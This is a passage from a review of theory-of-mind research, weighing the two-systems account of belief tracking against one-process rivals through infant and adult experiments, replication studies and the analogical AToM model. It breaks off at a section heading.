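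This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that there are two separate systems. The navigation program's two searches do not completely overlap either. The definition also depends on which processes are being considered, so adding a rival can change the result. If one reasoner using a simple description would make the same mistake about identity, the mistake is no longer a signature of a separate system.

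### One belief concept, used with more or less effort

Carruthers proposes a rival account in which people have a single system for ascribing mental states. In his view, this system already includes a simple concept of belief in infancy, which children gradually enrich as they learn more about minds. The system works automatically when it can, and otherwise people have to use working memory, search their long-term memory or reason deliberately.

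The melon story shows how an infant might track a false belief without having the concept of one. When the actor hides the slice in the green box, the infant represents her as believing that it is there. When the slice moves behind closed doors, the infant updates her own view of where it is but not the belief she attributes to the actor. She can acquire the concept of a false belief later by combining ideas she already has. Someone has a false belief if she believes something that is not so. Carruthers adds that answering a question is harder than watching a scene, because the child also has to work out what the questioner wants and what effect her reply will have.

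Carruthers acknowledges that this procedure is very similar to updating a registration. They differ in what the infant can ascribe. Suppose she can judge that all the balls in a box are red, and then sees someone look into the box. Carruthers sees no reason why she could not ascribe the same judgement to that person. On the two-systems account, her efficient system cannot do this, because a judgement about "all the balls" is not a relation to a particular object.

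Carruthers offers another explanation of why quick tracking fails when it matters how something looks to someone else. An observer usually has to mentally rotate a 6 to work out that a person across the table sees it as a 9. Mental rotation uses working memory even when no other person is involved. A slow response could therefore reflect the difficulty of rotation without showing that the quick system lacks the concept of seeing something *as* a 9.

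He gives a similar explanation for why adults are slow to answer unexpected questions about beliefs. They may infer the belief automatically but then have to retrieve it from long-term memory. In support, he cites an experiment in which adults were no longer slow when the question came sooner. Low and colleagues reply that the character in that experiment had just put a marker on the wrong container, which gave people a reason to think about what she believed. They distinguish automatic inferences, which people make whether or not they have a reason, from spontaneous ones, which people make without instructions but for some reason of their own. In other work, adults with no such reason did not infer a character's belief even when they had all the information they needed.

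This is good evidence against the claim that adults always infer beliefs automatically, but not against a single system that people use when they have a reason to. Low and colleagues' objection about infants is more damaging to the one-system view. If three-year-olds fail because they cannot hold back what they know, infants watching the melon should have the same trouble, but they seem to have none. One-system theorists therefore have to show that the other demands of answering a question are large enough to explain a delay of several years.

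### Fast and flexible at once

The philosopher Evan Westra challenges the trade-off behind step 6. If efficiency requires restrictions, background knowledge should not affect fast tracking, but Westra argues that it does. People's attention quickly follows the head movements of someone wearing goggles if they know the goggles are transparent, but not if they know the goggles are opaque, even though both pairs look the same. This suggests that even level-1 perspective-taking, judging what someone can see, uses information that is not visible in the scene.

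Defenders of two systems can reply that perspective-taking has two stages. Background knowledge may affect whose perspective an observer selects, while a restricted process works out what that person can see. Westra answers that nobody can take a perspective without first selecting it, so background knowledge can still affect the ability as a whole. Low and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a computer-drawn figure's point of view interferes with people's judgements only if they believe the figure can see. They use it to show that people track something mental and not merely the direction the figure faces, but it also shows that people's beliefs about the figure affect their fast responses.

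But "flexible" has two meanings in this dispute. A process can be flexible because many kinds of information affect it, or because it can represent many kinds of mental state. The evidence from the goggles shows the first kind of flexibility. An observer who uses background knowledge to decide whether someone can see an object may still be unable to represent how the object looks to her. The signature limits concern what the efficient system can represent, so the evidence from the goggles does not refute them.

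Westra's evidence about level-2 perspective-taking, judging how something looks to someone else, is a more serious challenge. When people sat opposite a live partner, they were slower to identify numerals such as 6 and 9, which look different from the other side of the table. In one experiment, this happened only when they thought the partner was also identifying the numerals. A registration does not include how an object looks, so it could not cause this slowing. Low and colleagues had relied on experiments that used a computer-drawn figure and found no such effect.

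Westra suggests that people in these experiments worked out a rule such as "when I see a 6, she sees a 9", stored it and then recalled it quickly. The two-systems account already allows for practice making slow reasoning fast, but Westra doubts that practice explains the result, because the interference depended on what people thought their partner was doing and because tracking her view only made their own task harder. But recalling a rule about 6 and 9 is much easier than working out how an unfamiliar object looks from the other side. The result shows that people can quickly use what they have already worked out through full perspective-taking, but not that they can quickly work out a new perspective of this kind.

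### Systems that cooperate

Christensen and Michael, in *From Two Systems to a Multi-Systems Architecture for Mindreading*, agree that several systems contribute to belief tracking and that some of them use simpler representations than an adult's concept of belief. They reject the idea that an efficient system must work largely on its own. Many specialised parts of the brain exchange information with other parts. The orbitofrontal cortex, for example, helps determine how valuable an outcome is by combining information from the senses and several other brain regions. They argue that a specialised system for tracking beliefs could likewise be efficient while using memory and general knowledge.

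They doubt that a small set of fixed rules could explain what infants do. In one study, 15-month-olds watched an actor with her back turned tilt a beam so that a ball rolled from one box to another. The infants seemed to expect her to know where the ball was, though she had not seen it move. They had no such expectation when the beam moved without her. Each new source of information would need another rule, and the sources can combine. With 10 factors that are each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, and with 20 there are more than a million. If each situation that changed the outcome needed its own rule, the list would soon be impossibly long.

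Christensen and Michael propose a causal model instead. A child who sees that a large ball is too big for a gap can predict what will happen with other balls and gaps, without a separate rule for each. Similarly, a child who understands that people get information by seeing something, being told about it or moving it themselves could combine these sources in new situations. She could also predict that someone who doesn't find an object where they expected it will search elsewhere.

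Their other main objection concerns goals. When the actor in the melon story approaches the green box, she might want the slice or the box itself, since she has registered both. To tell which, an observer must consider what she did earlier and what she seems to care about. These judgements affect one another, whereas Apperly and Butterfill had required registrations to affect action independently or through fixed rules. Michael and Christensen argued this further in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* (2016), the commentary that prompted Butterfill and Apperly's suggestions about the motor system and preferences.

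Butterfill and Apperly also replied that minimal theory of mind is compatible with increasingly sophisticated behaviour that involves general knowledge and deliberate control. Like the extra sources of registration, this helps the theory accommodate infants' successes but makes it harder to test.

The two sides have moved closer, and both cite the same long-term study. In it, children who passed a non-verbal false-belief task at 18 months were more likely to pass a spoken task about an object's location at four, but no more likely to pass one about a container's unexpected contents. Christensen and Michael take this as a sign that children gradually learn about particular kinds of situation. Low and colleagues cite the study when they allow that the two systems may exchange information during development. The two sides now disagree mainly about how much the systems share while someone is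 tracking a belief, which the study did not measure.

### How people ascribe full beliefs

The two-systems account explains the flexible system less fully than the efficient one. The four principles specify in detail how to track registrations, but for full beliefs the account mostly describes what people can do. Apperly and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the account does not yet fully explain how people ascribe such beliefs, and said that every rival theory has the same gap.

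Maxi's story shows how large the gap is. He might expect his mother to have moved the chocolate to the drawer, because she often does. Nothing in the story rules this out, yet nearly everyone over the age of four or five gives the same answer. Apperly and colleagues think that people agree because they have learned to make similar assumptions. They propose that an observer arrives at a belief in three stages:

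- **Exclude:** She rules out beliefs that the person could not have. Anna Karenina, for example, could have no opinions about smartphones.
- **Generate:** A few plausible beliefs come to mind. Which ones they are depends on her past interactions with other people.
- **Select:** She chooses the belief that others, including the person herself, would find most appropriate in the circumstances.

This proposal separates producing candidates from choosing among them, as Leslie's theory does, but Apperly and colleagues also try to explain where the candidates and the standards for choosing come from. They present the proposal as independent of the two-systems account, so it could be right whether people have one system or two.

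It nevertheless affects the 2009 argument, because Step 2 relied heavily on the idea that an observer might have to search through everything she knows. If shared experience brings a few good candidates to mind, she can usually avoid that search, and ascribing a full belief to someone familiar could be quick. Apperly and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and choosing between the candidates may still take effort. But people have less need for a second system to ascribe full beliefs if they can do it easily in everyday life.

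## What experiments on infants, children and adults show

Experimenters can measure how easily people ascribe full beliefs. In a 2006 study by Apperly and colleagues, adults told only to keep track of an object watched scenes in which a character ended up with a false belief. When unexpectedly asked about the character's belief, they answered more slowly than when asked where the object really was. People told to follow the character's belief showed no such delay. In *Reaction time profiles of adults' action prediction reveal two mindreading systems*, Edwards and Low take the slow answers as evidence that adults do not work out beliefs automatically, because an automatic process would have had the answer ready. But the delay could also come from slow retrieval from memory, as Carruthers suggests.

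Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) found that adults often fail to use what they know about another person's view. In their task, a "director" told a participant how to move objects around a vertical grid, but could see only some of the objects. When the director said "move the small candle", participants often attended to the smallest candle they could see, although the director could not see it. They still made this mistake after the experimenters had invited them to set up the grid from the director's side.

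Lin, Keysar and Epley (2010) used the same kind of instructions. People with less working memory were worse at taking the speaker's view into account, and a second task that demanded attention also made people worse at it.

Listeners' mistakes in the director task are awkward for the two-systems account, because the task only requires tracking what the director can see, which an efficient system should do easily. Apperly and Butterfill could reply that this system passes little information to the process that interprets speech. But they introduced efficient tracking partly to explain how people keep up with conversation, and it cannot do that if it does not affect how they understand what others say. A one-process theorist can explain the mistakes more easily, because a listener who stops at the first description of the scene will include the candle that only she can see. But that theorist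 still has to explain why people respond to someone else's view when it is irrelevant to their own task.

### The dot task and the ball task

The best-known evidence that adults work out what others see even when they don't need to comes from the dot task, which Samson, Apperly and colleagues published in 2010. Participants see a picture of a room with a computer-drawn avatar facing one wall and dots on one or both walls. They judge as fast as they can whether a given number matches the number of dots they see. They are slower when some of the dots are behind the avatar, even though its view is irrelevant to the task. Qureshi, Apperly and Samson (2010) then gave people a second task that took up their attention and self-control, and the avatar's view interfered with their answers more than it did without the second task. If working out that view had required the same resources, the view should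 have interfered less.

But an avatar that faces a wall also points at it, which may draw attention to the dots on that wall and make the rest harder to count. Santiesteban and colleagues (2014) replaced the avatar with an arrow, which can't see anything, and found the same interference. Conway and colleagues (2017) kept the avatar but changed whether it could see the dots, for example with transparent or opaque goggles, and this made no difference. Kulke and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, cite both studies as evidence for simpler explanations of such effects.

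These results conflict with the finding that an avatar's point of view interferes only if people believe the avatar can see. The conflict is unresolved, so the dot task is weak evidence for efficient tracking of what others see. It provides no evidence about tracking beliefs, because the avatar never has outdated information.

Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010) tested beliefs by showing adults films in which a ball went behind a screen and sometimes left again, while a character saw all or only part of this. The screen then dropped, and participants pressed a button if the ball was there. They were faster when they expected to see the ball, and also when only the character had reason to expect it, although the character's belief was irrelevant to their task.

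*Are All Beliefs Equal?* (2014) points out that, in these results, the character's belief that the ball was present made people faster, but the belief that it was absent did not interfere. The task might explain this asymmetry, since people responded only when they saw the ball. Registrations would also produce it, since they cannot record that an object is absent.

Phillips and colleagues (2015) reproduced the effect in a series of 13 experiments but traced it to a flaw in the design. Participants also had to respond to an attention check during each film, and its timing varied between conditions. These differences in timing, not the character's belief, produced the critical results. Other researchers have since reported a similar effect that they say the attention check can't explain. *Visibly constraining an agent modulates observers' automatic false-belief tracking* (2020) adapted the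 task and reported that observers track an agent's belief differently when something visibly prevents her from reaching the object. This fits Butterfill and Apperly's suggestion that the motor system helps an observer identify goals, but it would also fit a single process in which observers attend more to people who are able to act.

### A robot with two colours

Even if some fast responses do follow other people's beliefs, the two-systems account also predicts that they will fail when someone is mistaken about an object's identity. Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, tested this with three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults. Participants first learned that a man behind a screen always reached for blue objects and never for red ones. They then saw a toy dog-robot, red on one side and blue on the other, move between two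 boxes:

1. The robot moved from the left box to the right box with its blue side towards the man and its red side towards the participant.
2. In the right box, it turned round, so that the participant but not the man found out that it had two colours.
3. It went back to the left box with its red side towards the man.

The man should now think there are two robots, a red one on the left and a blue one still on the right, so he should reach to the right. A table of registrations predicts that he will reach to the left, because there is only one robot and he last encountered it there.

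In all three age groups, participants looked first and longer at the left box. When asked where the man would reach, older participants answered more accurately, and answers were better than chance from about age four. In an ordinary task about an object's location, all three groups looked at the correct place. The two-systems account predicts this contrast, but the contrast depends on people's eyes having followed the man's belief in the location task, and later work has cast doubt on whether they did.

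Edwards and Low found a similar contrast without measuring gaze. They showed 40 adults sequences of still pictures in which an actor watched an object go into a box, then sat behind a lowered blind while the object left. Participants had to choose between a picture of the actor reaching for the box and one of her sitting still. For half of them, the actor wanted blue objects and ignored red ones. The object in the location task was a blue or red ball. In the identity task, it was the two-coloured robot, which always showed the actor one colour and the participant the other.

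| Task | Colour the actor saw | Colour the participant saw | Correct picture | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Blue | Blue | Reaching | Fastest in this task |
| Location | Red | Red | Sitting still | Slower |
| Identity | Blue | Red | Reaching | Slower |
| Identity | Red | Blue | Sitting still | Fastest in this task |

People made errors on only 6% of trials in the location task and 9% in the identity task. They were fastest when they themselves had seen a blue object go into the box, by at least 348 milliseconds in the location task and 312 in the identity task. Their speed did not depend on what the actor thought was in the box. The difference between the tasks was reliable (F(1, 39) = 26.53, p < 0.001) and appeared again in 20 more adults whom Edwards and Low told to concentrate on where the object was.

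Each task also included sequences in which the object left the box while the actor watched and came back while she could not see. The results show that a glimpse of the wanted colour is not enough to speed people up. In the location task, people were slowest when the object in this sequence was a blue ball.

Edwards and Low argue that the efficient system registered a blue object in the box and made the participant's motor system prepare for a reach, and that the flexible system then chose the right picture. This explanation also has to assume that preparing for the actor's reach speeds up even the choice of the picture in which she sits still. Edwards and Low justify this assumption by pointing out that participants had to reach for a key themselves, but they did not measure motor activity.

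The same result is also a problem for the simplest one-process explanation. Suppose a single reasoner first described the object as blue, predicted a reach, and then corrected itself after considering what the actor had seen. The correction should have taken time, yet these were the fastest responses in the task. A one-process theorist could say that speed and choice reflect different things, but would then have to explain why the responses were so fast.

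Carruthers attributes such failures to the effort of mentally rotating the object. Edwards and Low reply that the same limit appears in identity tasks that do not involve rotation. They also cite evidence that people who are good at mental rotation are no better at judging how an object looks to someone else. Rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it may make the robot task harder.

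### Upright and upside-down faces

In *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024) looked for a related limit in children aged 14 and 15 months. An actor sat facing the child with two pictures of faces on the floor between them, one upright for him and one upright for the child. He repeatedly reached for faces of one orientation, for example those upright for him. Then he moved to the child's side, so they both saw the pictures the same way up, and reached for each kind of face in turn.

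If children understood which view had guided his choices, they should have looked longer when he switched to the other kind of face. Instead, the 20 children in the first experiment looked longer when he stayed with the faces in his preferred orientation (18.8 seconds on average) than when he switched (16.1 seconds; p = 0.041), as if he had been choosing by how the faces looked to the children.

In a second experiment, 32 children saw the actor make the same move across the room, but small barriers now hid one picture from him and the other from the child. This time the children looked longer when, from his own point of view, his choice changed (21.2 seconds against 16.9, p < 0.001). They could therefore work out how the move changed his view, as long as they only had to know which picture he could see.

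Woo and colleagues tried to make the task with the faces easier. In one version, the actor turned each picture round so that it was upright for him, but the children still judged by their own view. In another, he sat at the side of the room, so that neither face was upright for the child while he showed his preference. The 24 children in that experiment looked equally long at both kinds of reach, and a statistical comparison strongly favoured no difference. Using pictures that look like a duck or a rabbit depending on their orientation did not help, and neither did live performances. None of the seven experiments, which tested 206 toddlers in total, showed children using the actor's experience of the pictures, but a group of 35 four- and five-year-olds answered questions about similar scenes correctly.

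This is good evidence for a gap between level-1 and level-2 perspective-taking early in life. It supports the view, common to both accounts, that toddlers start from a simple description of other people. It does not involve false beliefs, and it does not show whether the older children had gained a second system or learned to give the old one a better description.

### Infants who pass identity tasks

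Other experiments suggest that infants do understand mistakes about identity. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) used two toy penguins, one of which came apart into two pieces but looked the same as the other when assembled. Infants aged 18 months watched an actor hide a key in the two-piece penguin and put the penguin back together. Later, while she was away, an experimenter assembled the two-piece penguin and put it under a transparent box, then covered the one-piece penguin with an opaque box.

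When the actor came back with her key, she could see one whole penguin. If she mistook it for the one-piece toy, she should look for the other penguin under the opaque box. The infants looked longer when she reached for the transparent box, as though they had expected her to make that mistake.

Butterfill, Apperly and others reply that infants could have reasoned about two types of penguin without considering the identity of either one. Other critics point out that the actor had never turned towards a whole penguin in the earlier scenes, so the infants may have looked longer just because they saw her do something new. Both explanations fit the result, but neither was part of the theory's original predictions.

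Scott, Richman and Baillargeon (2015) reported a result that is harder to explain in this way. Infants of about a year and a half watched a thief steal a toy that rattled and leave a silent one in its place. They seemed to expect the thief to use a silent toy that looked the same, and to expect the trick to work only if the owner did not usually shake her toy when she returned. A table of registrations doesn't distinguish a good substitute from a bad one, because the rattling toy is no longer in the owner's field and its entry stays the same whatever the thief leaves behind. To explain the result, a defender of registration would have to add a way for the owner to recognise objects by how they look.

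Woo and colleagues list several more successes. In some studies, including recordings of brain activity, toddlers took account of someone's mistake about an object with a misleading appearance, such as a brush that looks like a toy duck. In others, three-year-olds correctly said that a blue object would look green to an adult who saw it through a yellow screen. Their verbal answers showed level-2 perspective-taking a year before most children pass the standard false-belief task.

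They also list failures on the same kind of problem, in studies that recorded where young children looked or whether they helped someone appropriately. The successes are too varied for a single objection to dismiss them all. They are evidence against a strict limit that no infant should be able to overcome, and they fit better with early belief concepts or with a process that can produce richer descriptions in some settings than in others. But they do not establish either explanation without a clearer pattern in which tasks infants pass.

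### Four tasks, one replication

Much of the evidence for fast belief tracking comes from anticipatory-looking tasks, in which researchers record where people look just before someone searches for an object. Kulke and colleagues repeated four influential tasks with the original videos. They tested 119 adults in their main study but had to exclude some from each task.

In one task, an actress returned after a ball had moved from one box to another. The original researchers had found that people looked longer at the empty box if she falsely believed the ball was there. In the new sample, people spent about 7% of the time looking at the empty box whether her belief was true or false. Another 82 adults who did only this task also showed no difference. In another task, with animated triangles as characters, people's first looks no longer followed a false belief.

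The third task, which came from studies by Southgate, Senju and colleagues, had two versions. In both, a toy went into box 1, moved to box 2 and then left the scene, but the protagonist missed different parts of this:

- **She missed only the removal.** She should think that the toy is in box 2, and adults looked there.
- **She missed the move and the removal.** She should think that it is in box 1, but adults still looked more at box 2.

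In both versions, people looked at the place where the toy had last been. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated and others cannot?* (2019) tested this explanation by adding a version in which the protagonist saw the toy leave, and found some evidence that people were just following the toy. People who do this appear to track beliefs whenever the protagonist's belief matches the toy's last location.

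Only the location task from Low and Watts replicated fully. The average score was 0.35 (p < 0.001) on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean more looking at the place where the actress thought the object was. But the videos contained two hints about which side was correct. The object was always on that side in the practice trials, and in the test the actress turned towards that side just before the measurement began.

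Kulke and colleagues made new versions without these hints. The original video produced an average score of 0.29 in 20 people. With the practice trials balanced, the score was 0.20 in 16 people, and when the actress also turned the other way, it was −0.08 in 18. Neither of the last two scores differed reliably from zero or from the original score, so the results from these small groups do not prove that the hints caused the effect. The results do weaken the contrast Low and Watts relied on, between correct looks in the location task and incorrect ones in the identity task. Kulke and colleagues did not repeat the identity task.

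People who followed beliefs in one of the four tasks were also no more likely to do so in another. If a single efficient system guided their looks in all four, their results should have been somewhat correlated across tasks, but measures this noisy could have hidden the correlation.

Replications with young children have gone no better:

- Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed twice to reproduce the Southgate result, with 48 two- and three-year-olds and then with 78 children aged 25 months.
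- Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, included two of the original researchers and tested 160 children. Only about half looked at the right place even when the protagonist had no false belief.
- *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* (2015) found that 7 of 22 infants looked first at the place that matched the actor's belief, no better than chance.

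The result from Kampis and colleagues changes how the other failures should be interpreted, because if children do not predict what someone will do even in the simplest case, where they look cannot show whether they understand that person's belief. Tasks that let children act have similar problems. *Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes mixed results from attempts to repeat a study in which infants seemed to use an adult's belief to work out which object she meant.

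### A bear, a mouse and 47 laboratories

The ManyBabies 2 project brought together researchers on both sides of this dispute to build a better test. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months distinguish an agent who knows something from one who does not. They left false beliefs for later studies, because testing them would have little point if the method could not detect this simpler difference.

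*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full report. Toddlers and adults watched animated films in which a bear chased a mouse. The mouse ran through a tunnel with two exits and hid in a box beside one of them, and the bear followed it into the tunnel. In four practice films, both groups tended to look at the exit nearest the mouse before the bear came out. The researchers had therefore solved the problem Kampis and colleagues met.

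In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either watched the mouse move or was absent from when the mouse entered the tunnel until it reached its final hiding place. An observer who tracked what the bear had seen should look at the mouse's exit more often when the bear knew where the mouse was.

Adults, as predicted, looked more at the mouse's exit when the bear knew than when it did not. According to the fitted statistical model, that exit received about 58% of their looking at the two exits when the bear knew and 38% when it did not, and the data favoured a difference by more than 1,000 to 1. Toddlers showed the reverse, with about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it did not, and the data favoured a difference by about 21 to 1. The toddlers' first looks gave no clear result.

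The adult result is the strongest evidence in this literature that people keep track of what others have seen without being told to. But the adults had no second task or time limit, so the result does not show that they did this with little effort. Adults also looked more at the wrong exit when the bear was ignorant, although an ignorant bear has no reason to prefer that exit. They may have assumed that someone who does not know will get it wrong, a shortcut Fabricius attributes to four-year-olds. A table of registrations would not explain why they looked more at the wrong exit, because the bear last encountered the mouse going into the tunnel, which favours neither exit.

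The toddlers' result is harder to interpret, because they may have found the sequence too complicated. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals more often than toddlers did, and adults who looked back and forth more when the bear was watching were more likely to look at the mouse's exit later. Toddlers mostly watched the mouse, so they may have missed what the bear saw. The bear was also away for longer when it was ignorant, so toddlers may have forgotten the first box. The failure is unlikely to mean that toddlers cannot tell who has seen what, because the younger children in the barrier experiment could do so when researchers measured how long they looked at a completed action.

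### Evidence from the brain

Fast and slow belief tracking are more likely to share a process if they use the same brain regions. Two regions are usually active when adults answer questions about what others think: the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. *Are All Beliefs Equal?* used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow, to test whether these regions are also active when nobody asks about beliefs. Its subtitle reports that implicit belief attributions recruit "core brain regions of theory of mind". This favours a shared process, but the research builds on the ball task, whose behavioural effect is in dispute. A brain region can also do several jobs, so activity in the same region does not show that the same process is running.

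Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues (2020) found more direct evidence for two systems in three- and four-year-olds. Children who did better on spoken false-belief tasks tended to have a more mature structure in the temporoparietal junction and in the precuneus, near the back of the brain's midline. Success on a non-verbal task was associated with the structure of different regions, including the supramarginal gyrus, which is also involved in attention and in watching actions. But the tasks also differed in whether children had to understand and answer questions, and the difference in regions might reflect those demands.

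Southgate and Vernetti (2014) recorded electrical activity over the motor cortex, which changes when people expect to see someone move. Both six-month-olds and adults showed this change when an actor falsely believed that a ball was in a box in front of her, but not when she falsely believed that the box was empty. The response was strongest in the early trials, so the infants had probably not learned it during the experiment. Edwards and Low accept the finding but explain it by registration, since the actor had last encountered the ball in the box. The finding supports early tracking of some kind, but it doesn't show whether infants track registration or belief.

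### What survives

The evidence is most consistent where people only need to know what someone has or has not seen. Woo and colleagues note that findings of this kind in infants have replicated more often than findings about false beliefs. Some researchers have suggested that the false-belief tasks that do replicate are those children can solve by distinguishing knowledge from ignorance. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (2022) describes an experiment in which young children could move a mat to where they expected a character to arrive. As a group, they did better than chance, but 24 of the 47 moved it to the box with the object whether the character's belief was true or false.

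These findings weaken the fourth step of Apperly and Butterfill's argument, that adults, infants and some animals track *beliefs* efficiently. If people efficiently track only who has seen what, they still need a simple description of other agents, but it can be even simpler than a registration that goes out of date. The failed replications do not favour the one-process account, which is also meant to explain fast responses to false beliefs, so both accounts have less to explain if there are few such responses.

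There is better evidence that people's quick responses can differ from their considered decisions. *Logistic Mixed Models to Investigate Implicit and Explicit Belief Tracking* (2016) compared adults' early looks with their considered choices and found that one did not simply follow the other. The best statistical model suggested two systems. But it also counted against the idea that the fast one represents registrations, because people's early looks differed between true and false beliefs in a way that registrations should not have allowed.

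The robot task remains the hardest result to explain with a single process, because the speed of a response fitted one prediction while the correctness of the same response fitted another. The result comes from 60 adults and relies on inferring their motor activity from response times.

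## One process that redescribes the situation

The single reasoner in these explanations has so far been hypothetical. Rabkina and McFate built such a reasoner in 2022 by extending AToM (Analogical Theory of Mind), which Rabkina had developed with colleagues at Northwestern University. In AToM, an observer predicts what someone will do by recalling a similar episode and assuming that the same thing will happen again. If the prediction conflicts with something she can see, she adds the missing fact to her description of the scene and searches her memory again. Quick reasoning takes one round of this process, while slow reasoning takes several.

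On this view, children improve because they gain self-control, richer ways of describing situations and more memories. Adults still make childish mistakes because they often stop after one round of the process. Rabkina and McFate cite studies in which young children did well on difficult tasks after suitable training, and conclude that the ability does not develop through maturation alone. This is a weak argument against two systems, because Apperly and Butterfill also expect training to help the flexible system develop, and mention the influence of siblings.

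AToM also combines ideas from both sides of an older dispute about how people predict what others will do. "Theory theorists" think that people apply general rules about minds, while "simulation theorists" think that people imagine themselves in the other person's place. The philosopher Theodore Bach proposed that analogy could do both, and AToM implements a version of his idea. A single remembered episode works much like a simulation, except that the observer draws on what she did in such a situation rather than what she would do (Rabkina, 2020, *Analogical Theory of Mind*). Over time, the model merges similar episodes and drops details that appear in fewer than a fifth of them, until what remains works like a rule.

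### Matching two situations

AToM compares situations using structure-mapping, a theory of analogy. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed rules of comparison that depend only on the form of the descriptions, so none of the rules is specific to minds or any other subject. The same rules can match a city's government with a cell's nucleus, because each controls something larger, and one person's walk to the kitchen with another's.

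Rabkina and McFate illustrate the rules with an office worker who sees a colleague, Sam, walking to the kitchen. Their notation puts a relation first and the things it relates after it, so `(walks Sam kitchen)` means that Sam walks to the kitchen. One statement can contain another: `(believes Sam (locationOf cup kitchen))` means that Sam believes there is a cup in the kitchen. Suppose the observer's description of Sam contains both statements, and that she has two memories:

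- **Her own mistake:** `(believes self (locationOf cup kitchen))` and `(surprised self)`
- **Another colleague's walk:** `(walks Alex kitchen)`

Four rules determine how she can match Sam's case with each memory:

1. Each item in one description can match at most one item in the other. If Sam matches the observer's past self, Sam cannot also match the cup.
2. If two statements match, their contents must match too. Pairing the two beliefs means pairing Sam with the observer's past self, and the cup in the kitchen with the cup in the kitchen.
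3. Only identical relations match, so `believes` can match `believes` but not `walks`. The exception is when a larger matching structure supports a pairing of different relations.
4. Connected structures are better matches than isolated facts, especially when they include relations between relations, as when one fact causes another.

The Structure-Mapping Engine, the program that applies these rules, first pairs all statements that share a relation, even where the pairings conflict. It then groups compatible pairings, scores each group and combines the groups from the highest score down, leaving out any that would break a rule. Each pairing passes its score on to the pairings it contains, which favours nested statements.

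A simplified version of the scoring shows the effect. Each pairing starts with one point, and its total is added to the score of each of its parts. Matching Sam's walk with Alex's scores 5, with one point for `walks` and two each for the person and the kitchen. Matching Sam's belief with the observer's scores 11, with one point for `believes`, two each for the person and `locationOf`, and three each for the cup and the kitchen.

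The memory of the observer's own mistake is therefore the best match. It also contains a statement, `(surprised self)`, that has no counterpart in Sam's situation. Replacing the observer's past self with Sam gives `(surprised Sam)`, a prediction that Sam will be surprised. Analogy researchers call this a candidate inference because the match suggests it but does not guarantee it.

If the observer's description contains only Sam's walk, the memory of Alex is the better match. That memory includes no belief, goal or feeling, so the observer can infer nothing about Sam's mind. The results differ between the two cases only because the descriptions differ, since the rules are the same.

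However, the observer recalled her own mistaken belief only because her description of Sam already included a belief. A model that starts from what people can see has to turn a description without beliefs into one that includes them.

### Finding the right memory

Comparing Sam's case with every memory in this much detail would take too long, so AToM searches in two stages. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) designed this kind of search, which they called MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen"), to explain a difference between how people recall cases and how they compare them. People are reminded of a case mostly by superficial resemblance, but once they have two cases in mind, they judge similarity mainly by structure.

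The first stage counts how often each relation occurs in a description and ignores how the relations connect. For each memory, it multiplies each relation's count in Sam's case by its count in the memory, then adds the results. If the observer has recorded only that Sam is walking, the memory of Alex scores 1 and the memory of her own mistake scores 0, because it contains no walking. If she has also recorded Sam's belief, the memory of her own mistake scores 2, because both descriptions contain `believes` and `locationOf`, and the memory of Alex still scores 1.

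The second stage applies the full matching rules only to the memory with the highest count and up to two others whose counts are within 10% of the highest. A memory with a low count never reaches this stage, even if it would have been useful.

AToM also uses retrieval to handle the problem that any fact might turn out to matter. Similarity determines which part of the observer's experience comes to mind, so she does not have to search deliberately through everything she knows. Whether this is fast enough depends on how many memories she has. Rabkina cites an estimate that a model of an adult's memory might need more than 45 million examples, and the first stage of retrieval compares the current case with every available example. A brain might make these comparisons all at once, but the kitchen simulation does not test this.

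### Sam without a cup

For the simulation, Rabkina and McFate gave AToM a description of Sam walking to the kitchen and two memories. One was that teammates often go to the kitchen to get coffee, for which they need to bring a cup. The other was that the observer had once expected to find cups in the kitchen and found none. The model then worked through a loop:

1. Describe what the person is doing in a few facts, leaving out what the person knows or believes.
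2. Retrieve the most similar memory.
3. Use the memory to infer what else is true of the person.
4. Compare these inferences with a separate description of the real world.
5. If nothing conflicts, accept the inferences and stop.
6. If something conflicts, add the conflicting fact to the description and return to step 2, unless the number of retrievals has reached a preset limit.

Earlier versions of AToM used only one retrieval when reasoning. The new version needed two to understand Sam:

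| Retrieval | Description of Sam | Memory retrieved | Inferences | Conflict with the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walking to the kitchen | Teammates get coffee in the kitchen | Sam wants coffee and is carrying a cup | Sam has no cup |
| 2 | Walking to the kitchen without a cup | The observer expected cups in the kitchen and found none | Sam wants coffee, has no cup because of a belief that there are cups in the kitchen, and will be surprised | None |

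The new fact makes the second memory a good match. In Rabkina and McFate's notation, it would look something like `(not (carries Sam cup))`. When AToM retrieves that memory, it also retrieves the belief, which is how the model gets from a description without beliefs to one with them. An observer could then continue, perhaps by recalling that Sam dislikes coffee, until she is satisfied or decides that Sam is not worth more thought.

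Rabkina and McFate allowed the model up to five further retrievals, but it needed only one. When they limited it to a single retrieval in all, it inferred that Sam wanted coffee but inferred nothing about a mistaken belief or a coming surprise. It wrongly predicted that Sam was carrying a cup and had no retrievals left to correct the prediction. They compare this to an observer who is not interested in Sam or is concentrating on something else.

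### How much one scenario can establish

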